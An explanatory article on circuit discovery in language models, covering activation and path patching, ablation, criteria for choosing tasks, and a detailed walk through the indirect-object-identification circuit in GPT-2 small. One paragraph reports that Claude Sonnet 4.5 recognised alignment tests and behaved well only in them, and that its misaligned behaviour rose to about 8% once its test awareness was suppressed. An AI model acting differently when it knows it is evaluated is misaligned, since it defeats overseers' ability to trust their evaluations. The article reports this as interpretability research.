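# Choosing behaviours for circuit discovery: greater-than, docstring completion and other benchmark tasks

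## What a circuit study is and how it begins

A circuit study explains one behaviour of a neural network by finding the few internal parts that produce it. Such studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They first applied this approach to image-recognition networks and later to language models, which continue a given text, to study, for example, how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence.

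The behaviours are narrow for a practical reason. Researchers have worked out what some very small networks do across the whole range of their training data, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, judged the same feat intractable for language models, and so the field takes one task at a time. Somebody has to pick that task, write prompts that bring it out and decide how to score the answers, all before examining a single part of the model. Three picks from 2022 and 2023 became the standard test cases:

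- Indirect object identification (IOI). Prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Expected answer: "Mary", the name that the sentence has not repeated.
- Greater-than. Prompt: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Expected answer: any two-digit number from 33 to 99.
- Docstring completion. A docstring is the text inside a Python function that documents its arguments. The prompt below, with the descriptions cut, breaks off where an argument name should come. Expected answer: "shape".

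```
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """document string example

    :param state: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

These three behaviours are still in use. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to find circuits, and all twelve of its training behaviours were variants of these three.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model splits text in its own way. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". This matters because a circuit study usually scores the prediction of a single token, and a task whose answers span several tokens is awkward to score that way.

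The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector at each position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference of their logits, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable.

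Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to set a weight for each position, then outputs the weighted sum of the values. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so it can use information from earlier in the text only if an attention head has moved that information to the current position.

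What ties the components together is the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier components

Each component takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The stream does no computing itself. Because nothing is overwritten, the output of a head in layer 2 remains a separate term in the input to layer 10, unless a component in between adds a vector that cancels it. One can therefore draw the model as a graph with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can take its output as input, however many layers apart they are.

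Circuit studies usually examine GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. Its graph has 144 attention heads (twelve in each of twelve layers), twelve MLP layers, an input node and an output node. Khadka counts roughly 32,000 edges among them, treating each head's query, key and value as separate receivers. In a circuit study, researchers try to show that a small fraction of these edges is enough for the behaviour they are studying.

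### Circuits and patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI task, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model responsible for some behaviour. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) defines it more strictly, as a minimal subgraph that suffices to compute the task. In practice, "minimal" deserves little weight. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components, and test only whether the set they have is sufficient.

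Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether a behaviour depends on a particular component. The basic intervention is activation patching, which uses a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a nearly identical corrupted prompt in which one piece of information is missing or different. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". Researchers first run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its internal values, or activations. They then run it on the clean prompt, replace one component's output with the saved value, let the rest of the run proceed, and compare the logits with those of an untouched clean run.

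Here is how the reading goes for one attention head. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 8.5 | 12.5 | −4.0 |
| Clean prompt, one head's output from the corrupted run | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The swap lowers the logit difference by 3.5. Replacing everything would have lowered it by 9, from 5.0 to −4.0, so this one head accounts for about 39% of the gap. "Rome" is still the more likely answer, but its odds have fallen from about 148 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. An experimenter who checked only the top answer would have missed this effect. If the patched run had given a difference of 4.9, the head would have looked almost irrelevant. The experimenter repeats the swap for every head and MLP layer in turn to find which ones matter.

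The map shows only where the two prompts differ in ways that affect the answer, so it misses whatever they share. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation locates the parts that respond to the language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and a version ending in "country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the building the model retrieves. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts that ask which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that respond merely to the presence of a political leader.

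The direction of the swap matters too. In the table, a corrupted value goes into a clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. Putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests instead whether that value is enough to restore the answer. Suppose a late component gives the right answer only if heads A and B both supply clean values. Corrupting either head in a clean run breaks the answer, so the experimenter finds both. Restoring just one in a corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, so the experimenter finds neither. If a clean value from either head is enough, corrupting one does not break the answer, but restoring one repairs it. Both arrangements can occur in real transformers, the second in the form of backup heads, so a component that seems to have no effect in one test may change the answer in the other.

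### Following single edges

Patching a component changes its output for everything downstream. If the answer changes, the component may have acted on the logits directly, or it may have changed the input of a later component that did. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish these two cases.

Hanna and colleagues illustrate path patching with MLP 10, which is in the second-to-last layer because numbering starts at zero. In their clean prompt, a war begins in a year such as 1732, and their corrupted prompt changes the last two digits to 01. They send MLP 10's output on the corrupted prompt directly to the logits, while the attention heads and MLP in layer 11 still receive its output on the clean prompt. Any change in the model's output must then come from MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits.

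Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this into a general method. Take a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each adding its output to the stream. On an input *x* it computes

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Label the copies separately:

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

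If we now replace only *x*₃ with the corrupted input and the output stays the same, the second layer does not use what the first layer wrote, at least on these prompts. The same method works for any set of routes in any such graph. But it comes to take a lot of computation, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, patch single edges instead of full routes in their own experiments.

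### Removing everything else

Researchers test a candidate circuit by ablating (switching off) the rest of the model, which means replacing each component's actual output with another value. Zero is the simplest substitute, but later components may depend on a head's usual output as a kind of constant offset, which zero removes. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used the mean output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. A head that normally outputs a name then still outputs something name-like, but with no information about which name. Resample ablation takes the substitute from a single corrupted prompt, so it is the same operation as the swap in the table above.

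A circuit is faithful to the extent that the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside it. Faithfulness also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations, since using average values tests the circuit differently from using values from a misleading prompt.

### The workflow

Conmy and colleagues reviewed existing circuit studies and found that they followed much the same procedure. Researchers start with a behaviour, a set of prompts that reproduces it, and a metric for how well the model performs. Conmy and colleagues call the set of prompts a dataset, although the model isn't trained on it. For IOI, the metric is the logit difference between the two names. For greater-than, which has many right answers, it is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones.

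Next the researchers decide how finely to divide the model. They usually use heads and MLP layers as nodes, but they can also use single neurons or give each token position its own node. GPT-2 small has under 12,000 edges if each head counts as one receiver, compared with the 32,000 it has when queries, keys and values are counted separately. The choice also limits what the study can find. The docstring researchers treated token positions separately and saw one attention head doing two different jobs at two places in the prompt. Conmy and colleagues later ran their algorithm on the same model without separating positions, to save computing time, so its output could not have shown that the head did two jobs.

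The researchers then start patching, typically working backwards from the output. They find which edges into the output matter, move to the components those edges come from, test those components' incoming edges, and discard whatever makes no difference. This is slow by hand, and it is the only stage that Conmy and colleagues set out to automate. Their algorithm, ACDC, goes through the graph from output to input and removes each edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. They tested it largely by comparing its circuits with those found by hand.

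The resulting diagram doesn't explain what the surviving components do, so researchers still have to interpret them. In the greater-than study, this meant showing that certain attention heads pass on the start year and that late MLP layers raise the logits of the years after it.

Researchers working by hand went through this loop more than once, changing the prompts or the granularity until they were satisfied with the explanation. Khadka describes the same workflow for an automated method, but treats defining the behaviour and the graph as a step done once per behaviour, before the search starts. This suits a program that needs fixed inputs, but it removes chances for a researcher to notice that the prompts are wrong.

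### What the search takes as given

ACDC takes a graph, clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold. It cannot check whether the prompts represent the behaviour named in the paper's title. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so changing the dataset changes the behaviour. In their example, a researcher asks a model which of two animals is bigger, hoping to find where it stores facts about animals. Some animal names are more common words than others, so the results will also include components that favour common words. Adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger" cancels out that preference on average, provided the researcher averages before comparing the circuit with the model. Whether the animal circuit includes a word-frequency component therefore depends on how the researcher writes the prompts.

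In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when a dataset mixes two tasks. They first found separate circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for adding numbers and for recalling which object is in which box, two tasks with little in common. On their faithfulness scale, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 that it does no better than a model with every edge ablated. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. They then shuffled the two sets of prompts together in equal parts and ran the same search. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, slightly above the 0.60 of the circuit found for the boxes alone. Almost all of its edges (98%) had already appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit,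 which could not be detected from the faithfulness score.

No researcher would mix those two tasks by accident, but a task with a single name may hide a similar mixture, and there is some evidence that this happens. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for subject-verb agreement depending on the sentence template. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list all the templates.

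## How to judge whether a behaviour is suitable

A circuit search does not test whether its task is suitable, so the researcher has to judge that first. This involves eight checks, which mostly require only the model's outputs and its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A behaviour that fails one check may still be worth studying if it is described more narrowly.

### What the model does, and by what rule

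The model has to do the task reliably and well above chance. Patching measures how far the metric moves from its clean value towards its corrupted one, and these values are too close together if the model can barely do the task. If the logit difference averages 0.3 over 50 prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.28, so the researcher cannot distinguish the average from zero, let alone divide it among 156 components. To check for this, the researcher can run a few hundred prompts, compare the accuracy with guessing (a half for two names, a seventh for seven weekdays), and break the result down by answer and by wording.

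A model can score well on a task without using the information the task depends on. One that always answered "99" would be right on every greater-than prompt, so Hanna and colleagues also checked that GPT-2's answers depend on the start year. Rai and colleagues consider circuit study meaningful only for behaviours that a model reliably exhibits. They studied each model only on tasks it did reasonably well, which meant using GPT-2 small for only two of their four tasks.

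The task also needs an input-output rule that a short program could follow to return the right answer for any prompt of the agreed form. With such a rule, researchers can generate thousands of prompts and specify in advance what the circuit has to compute. Conmy and colleagues add that a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. A researcher can test the rule by giving it to a colleague with some fresh prompts and comparing answers. If they disagree, or the program keeps needing new exceptions, the behaviour is still undefined. "Writes politely" clearly fails this test. Naming a country's capital is a harder case, because the answers are easy to score but the only rule is a table of facts. Researchers might locate where the model looks up the capitals and still find no algorithm to explain.

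### What patching can measure

The answer should be readable at one token position. If an answer spans several tokens, the later ones are often easy to predict from the first, perhaps by a different mechanism, and a right and a wrong answer may share their first token. This can be checked by passing every answer, with its leading space, through the model's own tokenizer. Hanna and colleagues, for example, left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer always turns "1700" into a single token, so the model never saw it split into "17" and "00" in training. If a task fails this check, the model scores low on answers that it would readily give in another form. Meeting the requirement can also narrow the task. Rai and colleagues studied addition only where both the numbers and their sum were single tokens.

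A corrupted prompt should remove one piece of information and leave the rest. It should also have the same number of tokens as the clean prompt, because patching copies a value at, say, the ninth position of one run into the ninth position of the other. When the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, the preference for the original answer should disappear, but the total probability of all answers of the right kind should stay roughly the same. If that total collapses, the change has also removed the information that a name or a year should come next, and the patching results will mix the two effects. A careless substitute word can cause similar problems. The docstring researchers once swapped "param" for "arg" as if the two were equivalent, and the result confused them until they realised that the model treats "param" specially.

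The model should be small enough for exhaustive patching. Swapping each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers once, on 50 prompt pairs, takes 7,800 runs. Testing all 32,000 edges separately takes 1.6 million. Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 13 million edges even if each head counts as one receiver. That is over a thousand times as many as GPT-2 small has when counted the same way, and each run takes more than 500 times the arithmetic. Researchers usually notice that their model is too big when they are tempted to coarsen the graph. Size is less of a limit than it used to be, because edge effects can now be estimated from gradients, which takes much less computation than patching edges one by one. Rai and colleagues used such a method on models of seven and eight billion parameters. The estimates can be wrong, though, so the important edges still need to be patched.

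### Whether there is a mechanism worth finding

Most tasks allow more than one algorithm, and on most prompts these algorithms give the same answer. A model that completes "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" with "French" may have stored a fact about the actress, or may associate French-looking names with the word "French". Only prompts about people whose names suggest the wrong language can distinguish these explanations. So the researcher writes each candidate algorithm as a rule, generates prompts on which the rules give different answers, and counts how often the model's answers follow each rule. The docstring researchers did this by adding extra arguments to the function, so that counting lines no longer gave the right name. The check fails if no such prompts exist or if the model's answers split between the rules. In either case a search will still return a circuit, but the behaviour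 alone gives little reason to prefer one explanation of that circuit over another.

The task should need several components working together. A model can in principle complete "United" with "States" from the current token alone, without any attention heads, and a circuit with one part has no internal connections to explain. One test is to compare the model under study with a table of common word pairs, and then with models that have one or two layers, on the same prompts. If these do about as well, there may be little for circuit discovery to find. A shallow model's success is stronger evidence than its failure, because a model that fails may have had too little training rather than too few layers.

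It also helps if the behaviour occurs in ordinary text. Training favours using parameters for patterns that come up often, whereas a contrived prompt may activate a mix of mechanisms that normally do other things. The researcher can count instances in a sample of text like the training data, then reword the prompts in ways that a human reader would hardly notice to see whether the behaviour persists. A behaviour is unsuitable if it appears with only one wording, or if it belongs to a kind of text that was rare in the model's training data. Closing HTML tags, for example, is a poor task for GPT-2 but a reasonable one for a model trained on code.

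### Where the checks conflict

No real task comfortably passes every check, partly because improving a task on one check can make it worse on another. For example, prompts that distinguish between rival algorithms tend to be odd. In the docstring study, adding extra arguments made the text less natural and the model less accurate.

The worst conflict is between how easy a behaviour is to analyse and how closely it resembles what larger models do. Hanna and colleagues faced it at the start of the greater-than study. GPT-2 small was an ideal size for detailed work, but its size also made it worse at mathematics, so they had to design a simple task it could do. The gap had widened by December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models,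 long chains of reasoning and actions taken in complex environments.

One of the team's own examples matters more than any behaviour that would meet these criteria, but it is poorly suited to circuit discovery. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. No short program gives the right answer, the answer takes many tokens, and turning a test into a convincing real situation changes far more than one fact. Anthropic's researchers studied the behaviour without a circuit, using a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction linked to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

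When no task passes every check, it is usually better to choose one that is unnatural or too simple, and narrow the claim to match, than one that the model cannot do reliably or that has no well-matched corrupted prompt. An unnatural or simple task still gives patching results that can be interpreted, even if they are about something less interesting. Without reliable performance and a well-matched corrupted prompt, the results cannot be interpreted at all.

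### Screening a new candidate

One candidate behaviour for GPT-2 small is naming the next weekday, with prompts like "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is". Seven start days in 20 wordings give 140 prompts. All counts, logits and probabilities in the table are invented.

| Check | Result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and above chance | Right day ranks first of the seven on 126 of 140 prompts (90%, against 14% for guessing), but on only 11 of 20 that start from Sunday | Pass, except Sunday |
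| Input-output rule | Next day in a cycle of seven; two people agree on every prompt | Pass |
| One token position | Each weekday, with its leading space, is one token | Pass |
| Clean corruption | Changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" moves the logit difference between "Wednesday" and "Saturday" from 3.0 to −2.8; total probability of weekdays goes from 62% to 60% | Pass |
| Rivals separable | With "yesterday was" in place of "tomorrow is", the model still names the following day on 98 of 140 prompts and the preceding day on 28 | Fail under this name |
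| Several components | A one-layer model is right on 77 of 140 prompts (55%) | Doubtful |
| Small model | 156 heads and MLP layers | Pass |
| Ordinary text | In a million web pages, 40 sentences like the prompts, but 5,000 lists of weekdays in order | Weak for the sentence, good for the list |

The "yesterday" prompts are the strongest evidence that the model is not working out dates. At least two rules turn Tuesday into Wednesday: one takes account of the word "tomorrow", while the other just gives the weekday that normally follows the last one mentioned. They agree on all 140 original prompts, so 90% accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. They give different answers to "If today is Tuesday, yesterday was", and the model mostly gives Wednesday, which is the second rule's answer. The text search supports the same conclusion, since lists of weekdays would teach a model the order of the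 days but nothing about "tomorrow".

Prompts also cannot distinguish a stored table of seven pairs from a procedure that adds one and wraps round after Sunday, because there are only seven possible inputs and both give the same answer to each. Patching might help, for instance by showing whether the same heads also continue lists of months, but a researcher who plans to write "the model computes the successor" should know beforehand that the behaviour alone cannot justify the word "computes". The 20 Sunday prompts need separate treatment because the model is close to failing on them, and including them in the average would blur the effect of every component.

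The task would make a decent first exercise or a quick trial for a new search method if it were renamed "continuing the weekday cycle" and limited to the six other start days, though one attention head may turn out to account for much of the behaviour. It is unsuitable for studying how a model reasons about time. That would require prompts that mix "tomorrow" and "yesterday", so that the answer depends on both the day and the direction, and a model that answers both kinds correctly. Such a model would probably be larger, so the more relevant task would again be harder to study.

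### The objection that the checks select easy behaviours

Applying these checks strictly selects behaviours that are easy to explain, and success on them may be weak evidence about the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this problem "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 1,000 behaviours, 40 of them pass the checks, and researchers explain 36 of those. Their success rate is 90% on the 40, but they have no estimate for the other 960.

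This is worse than an ordinary small-sample problem because the excluded behaviours differ in known ways. Requiring a one-token answer leaves out anything the model builds up over a paragraph, and requiring a rule leaves out tasks that need judgement. When a person can write the rule as a short program, the researcher also starts with a good hypothesis, but engineers train neural networks largely for jobs that nobody knows how to program. Coming up with the hypothesis may well be the hard part, and the standard tasks hardly test it. Unreported screening adds to the problem. If a group tries ten tasks and publishes only the one with a tidy circuit, readers will overestimate how common tidy circuits are.

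The usual defence of easy tasks is that methods need tractable cases to be tested on. Researchers can't check whether a search algorithm has found the right edges for a behaviour that nobody understands. Conmy and colleagues used circuits found by hand as a reference, and saw that the algorithms they compared were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. Easy tasks can also reveal things that matter elsewhere. Researchers studying IOI found heads that take over when others fail, and Google DeepMind now lists this kind of self-repair among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still looks far off.

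Using an easy task to test a method is reasonable, but this defence covers less than people often use it for. A method that cannot find a simple circuit in GPT-2 small is unlikely to find a complicated one in a model hundreds of times larger, so failure is informative. Success only justifies testing the method on a harder task. The defence also doesn't help a paper that presents its circuit as a finding about language models in general, because it justifies the task only as a way to test methods.

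Google DeepMind's team proposed a stricter standard for test tasks: success should convince you that you are closer to your real goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activations into parts that people can interpret, and for a long time judged progress by how accurately those parts reproduced the original activations. They say they learned far more once they tried the tool on concrete tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on it to cope better with unfamiliar data, but these mostly did not. Agreement with a hand-found circuit could mislead in the same way. It is easy to measure, but we need separate evidence of how well it predicts success on harder behaviours.

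Not everyone accepts that standard. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The post itself describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not call for an end to it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep theories of how models work, but urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not just toy problems chosen to show off a method.

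The argument from curiosity is fair, but it supports following a puzzle wherever it leads, which is different from picking a task because it passes eight checks. Practice exercises need no further justification. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, offer small networks for readers to reverse-engineer, trained on jobs such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. For research, the objection is strong enough to change what a study should report. The researcher should list the candidates that failed the screening and, before patching begins, name one harder behaviour on which to try the same method afterwards.

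## Indirect object identification: one right name out of two

IOI passes most of these checks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the earliest and best-known circuit analyses. A model can complete a prompt without any real grasp of grammar, because the answer is the name that appears only once.

### The prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for the places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position. In most templates one person gives something to another, but in two the people argue and the sentence ends in "said to".

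Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the recipient and B the giver, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" has the order ABBA. Swapping the first two names gives BABA, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary". The dataset needs both orders because a model could score perfectly on ABBA prompts alone by repeating the first name in the sentence, or on BABA prompts alone by repeating the second.

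The comparison prompts, called ABC, use the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". A name should still come next, but nothing in the prompt determines which one. Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over ABC prompts. An average over the ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name was repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one.

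### Why the metric compares two names

With two candidates and one right answer, the obvious measure is how far the model prefers one to the other. Let *r* be the final vector at the last position, and let *u* stand for the vector that the unembedding uses to score a token. Then

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = *r* · (*u*(Mary) − *u*(John))

Since *r* is a sum of component outputs, each component adds its own amount to the difference, apart from a final normalisation that rescales the whole sum. A component that raises both names' logits equally adds nothing, so the metric isolates the choice between the names from everything that makes the model expect a name.

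Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, and most of the rest went to tokens that the logit difference ignores.

Sometimes the model produces one of those other tokens. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts freely and counted an answer as right only if it began with the recipient's name. Accuracy was 79.7%. Most of the failures involved "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The pattern held when they redrew the prompts, with failure rates on "the keys" between 75% and 93%. A plausible explanation is that the model tends to follow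 "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If so, it may still rank Mary above John on these prompts, and a study based on logit difference would then count them as successes.

### The circuit on one sentence

An example of an ABBA prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's heads into seven classes.

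| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they mainly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
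| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies |

The circuit first detects that "John" has occurred before, in two ways. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first. Separately, previous-token heads copy information about "John" onto the next word, "went", which lets induction heads at the second "John" find "went". In other settings, an induction head uses this match to predict a repeat, so after seeing "John went" it raises the logit of "went" after the next "John". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign of where the first "John" is, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

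All this happens at the second "John", but the model has to predict the name at the final "to". S-inhibition heads carry the information there. Their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise that name's logit.

Wang and colleagues checked separately that name movers copy whatever name they attend to. They passed 1,000 name tokens through each head's value and output weights, as if the head attended only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

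The signal from the S-inhibition heads could mean "avoid the word John" or "avoid the name at that place in the sentence". To find out, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. A prompt with different names in the same positions preserves the place but not the name. The same sentence in the other name order preserves the name but reverses the place. Losing the name lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, whereas reversing the place lowered it to −0.99, so that the model now preferred the wrong name. Across all six combinations they tried, the result was roughly

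logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if that signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. The circuit relies mainly on a pointer to a position and less on the identity of the repeated name. Moving the whole sentence further along by adding words in front made no difference, which suggests that the pointer encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

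### Negative name movers

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its logit. Removing both heads from the circuit raises its average logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake incurs a high loss in training.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. If earlier components predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. They also found that the head makes the model less overconfident, which fits the hedging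 idea, but they could not say whether that is why it forms.

The term "negative name mover" describes how a general-purpose head behaves on IOI prompts, where the copied word happens to be the right one. A researcher with only IOI data could not tell that the head is general-purpose, and might reasonably conclude that GPT-2 has heads whose function is to get names wrong.

### Backup name movers

The three name movers have the largest direct positive effect on the answer, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the right name, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as backup name movers. They acknowledge that the cut-off, an effect above 2%, was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second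 "John" and lowers its logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead it to develop backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Compensation also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it on ordinary text for many heads in the later layers of a model with about a billion parameters, although the repair was usually incomplete.

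If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so the logit of "Mary" recovers somewhat even without the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on IOI to the two negative heads. In the intact model, the name movers' output reduces the attention that backup heads pay to the name being copied. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

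"Backup" is therefore a misleading word, because it suggests that the heads wait for a failure and then switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this idea in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by gradually changing an earlier component's signal from its normal value to its value on a contrasting prompt, and measuring a later component's contribution at each step. A true backup should do nothing until the signal has weakened past some point, whereas a component that the signal always holds back should respond in proportion from the start. Of the ten IOI heads they could test, seven responded in a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal even in the untouched model. The other three did not fit, and the paper is a recent preprint with most of its evidence from a true-or-false task in larger models. Still, the result agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found about the same heads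 by other means.

A researcher who studied IOI using only knockouts would conclude that the name movers are nearly irrelevant.

### How much the circuit explains

The seven classes contain 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. With every other head ablated, the average logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance. That figure depends on the choice of ablation and on the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the full model's logit difference dropped to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore account for how information about the names moves through the model, but for little of what happens to it in between.

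The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the negative heads, the backups and a few weaker heads. The simpler circuit fell short of the full model by only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it beats the circuit they published. They argued for the larger circuit on completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit fails this test badly because, unlike the full model, it has nothing to replace the name movers. The larger circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets, some of which left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model. That is nearly the whole of the original 3.56, so the circuit is missing something important.

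Their last test used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model picks the name that has not been repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John hands something over. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Errors rose as predicted, but the model still preferred "Mary" on about three quarters of the prompts, where the rule "drop every repeated name" gives no answer. It must be using some other cue as well, which the standard prompts cannot identify because the unrepeated name in them is always the recipient.

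### What the task leaves out

IOI suited a first large circuit study because it uses ordinary English but can be solved in three steps: list the names, drop the repeated one, and output the other. Comparing the two names also gives a simple way to score every component.

The same features make the task narrow. The answer is always a word already in the prompt, so the model only has to choose between two candidates and copy one, without recalling a fact or working anything out. Because both the metric and the ABC prompts cancel whatever makes a name likely, the circuit does not explain why GPT-2 expects a name after "gave a drink to", which is arguably the more linguistic half of the problem.

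The task is also very easy for newer models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports 99.9% accuracy for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. But larger models may use a different circuit. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some did not attend to either name.

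### The same choice with two heads

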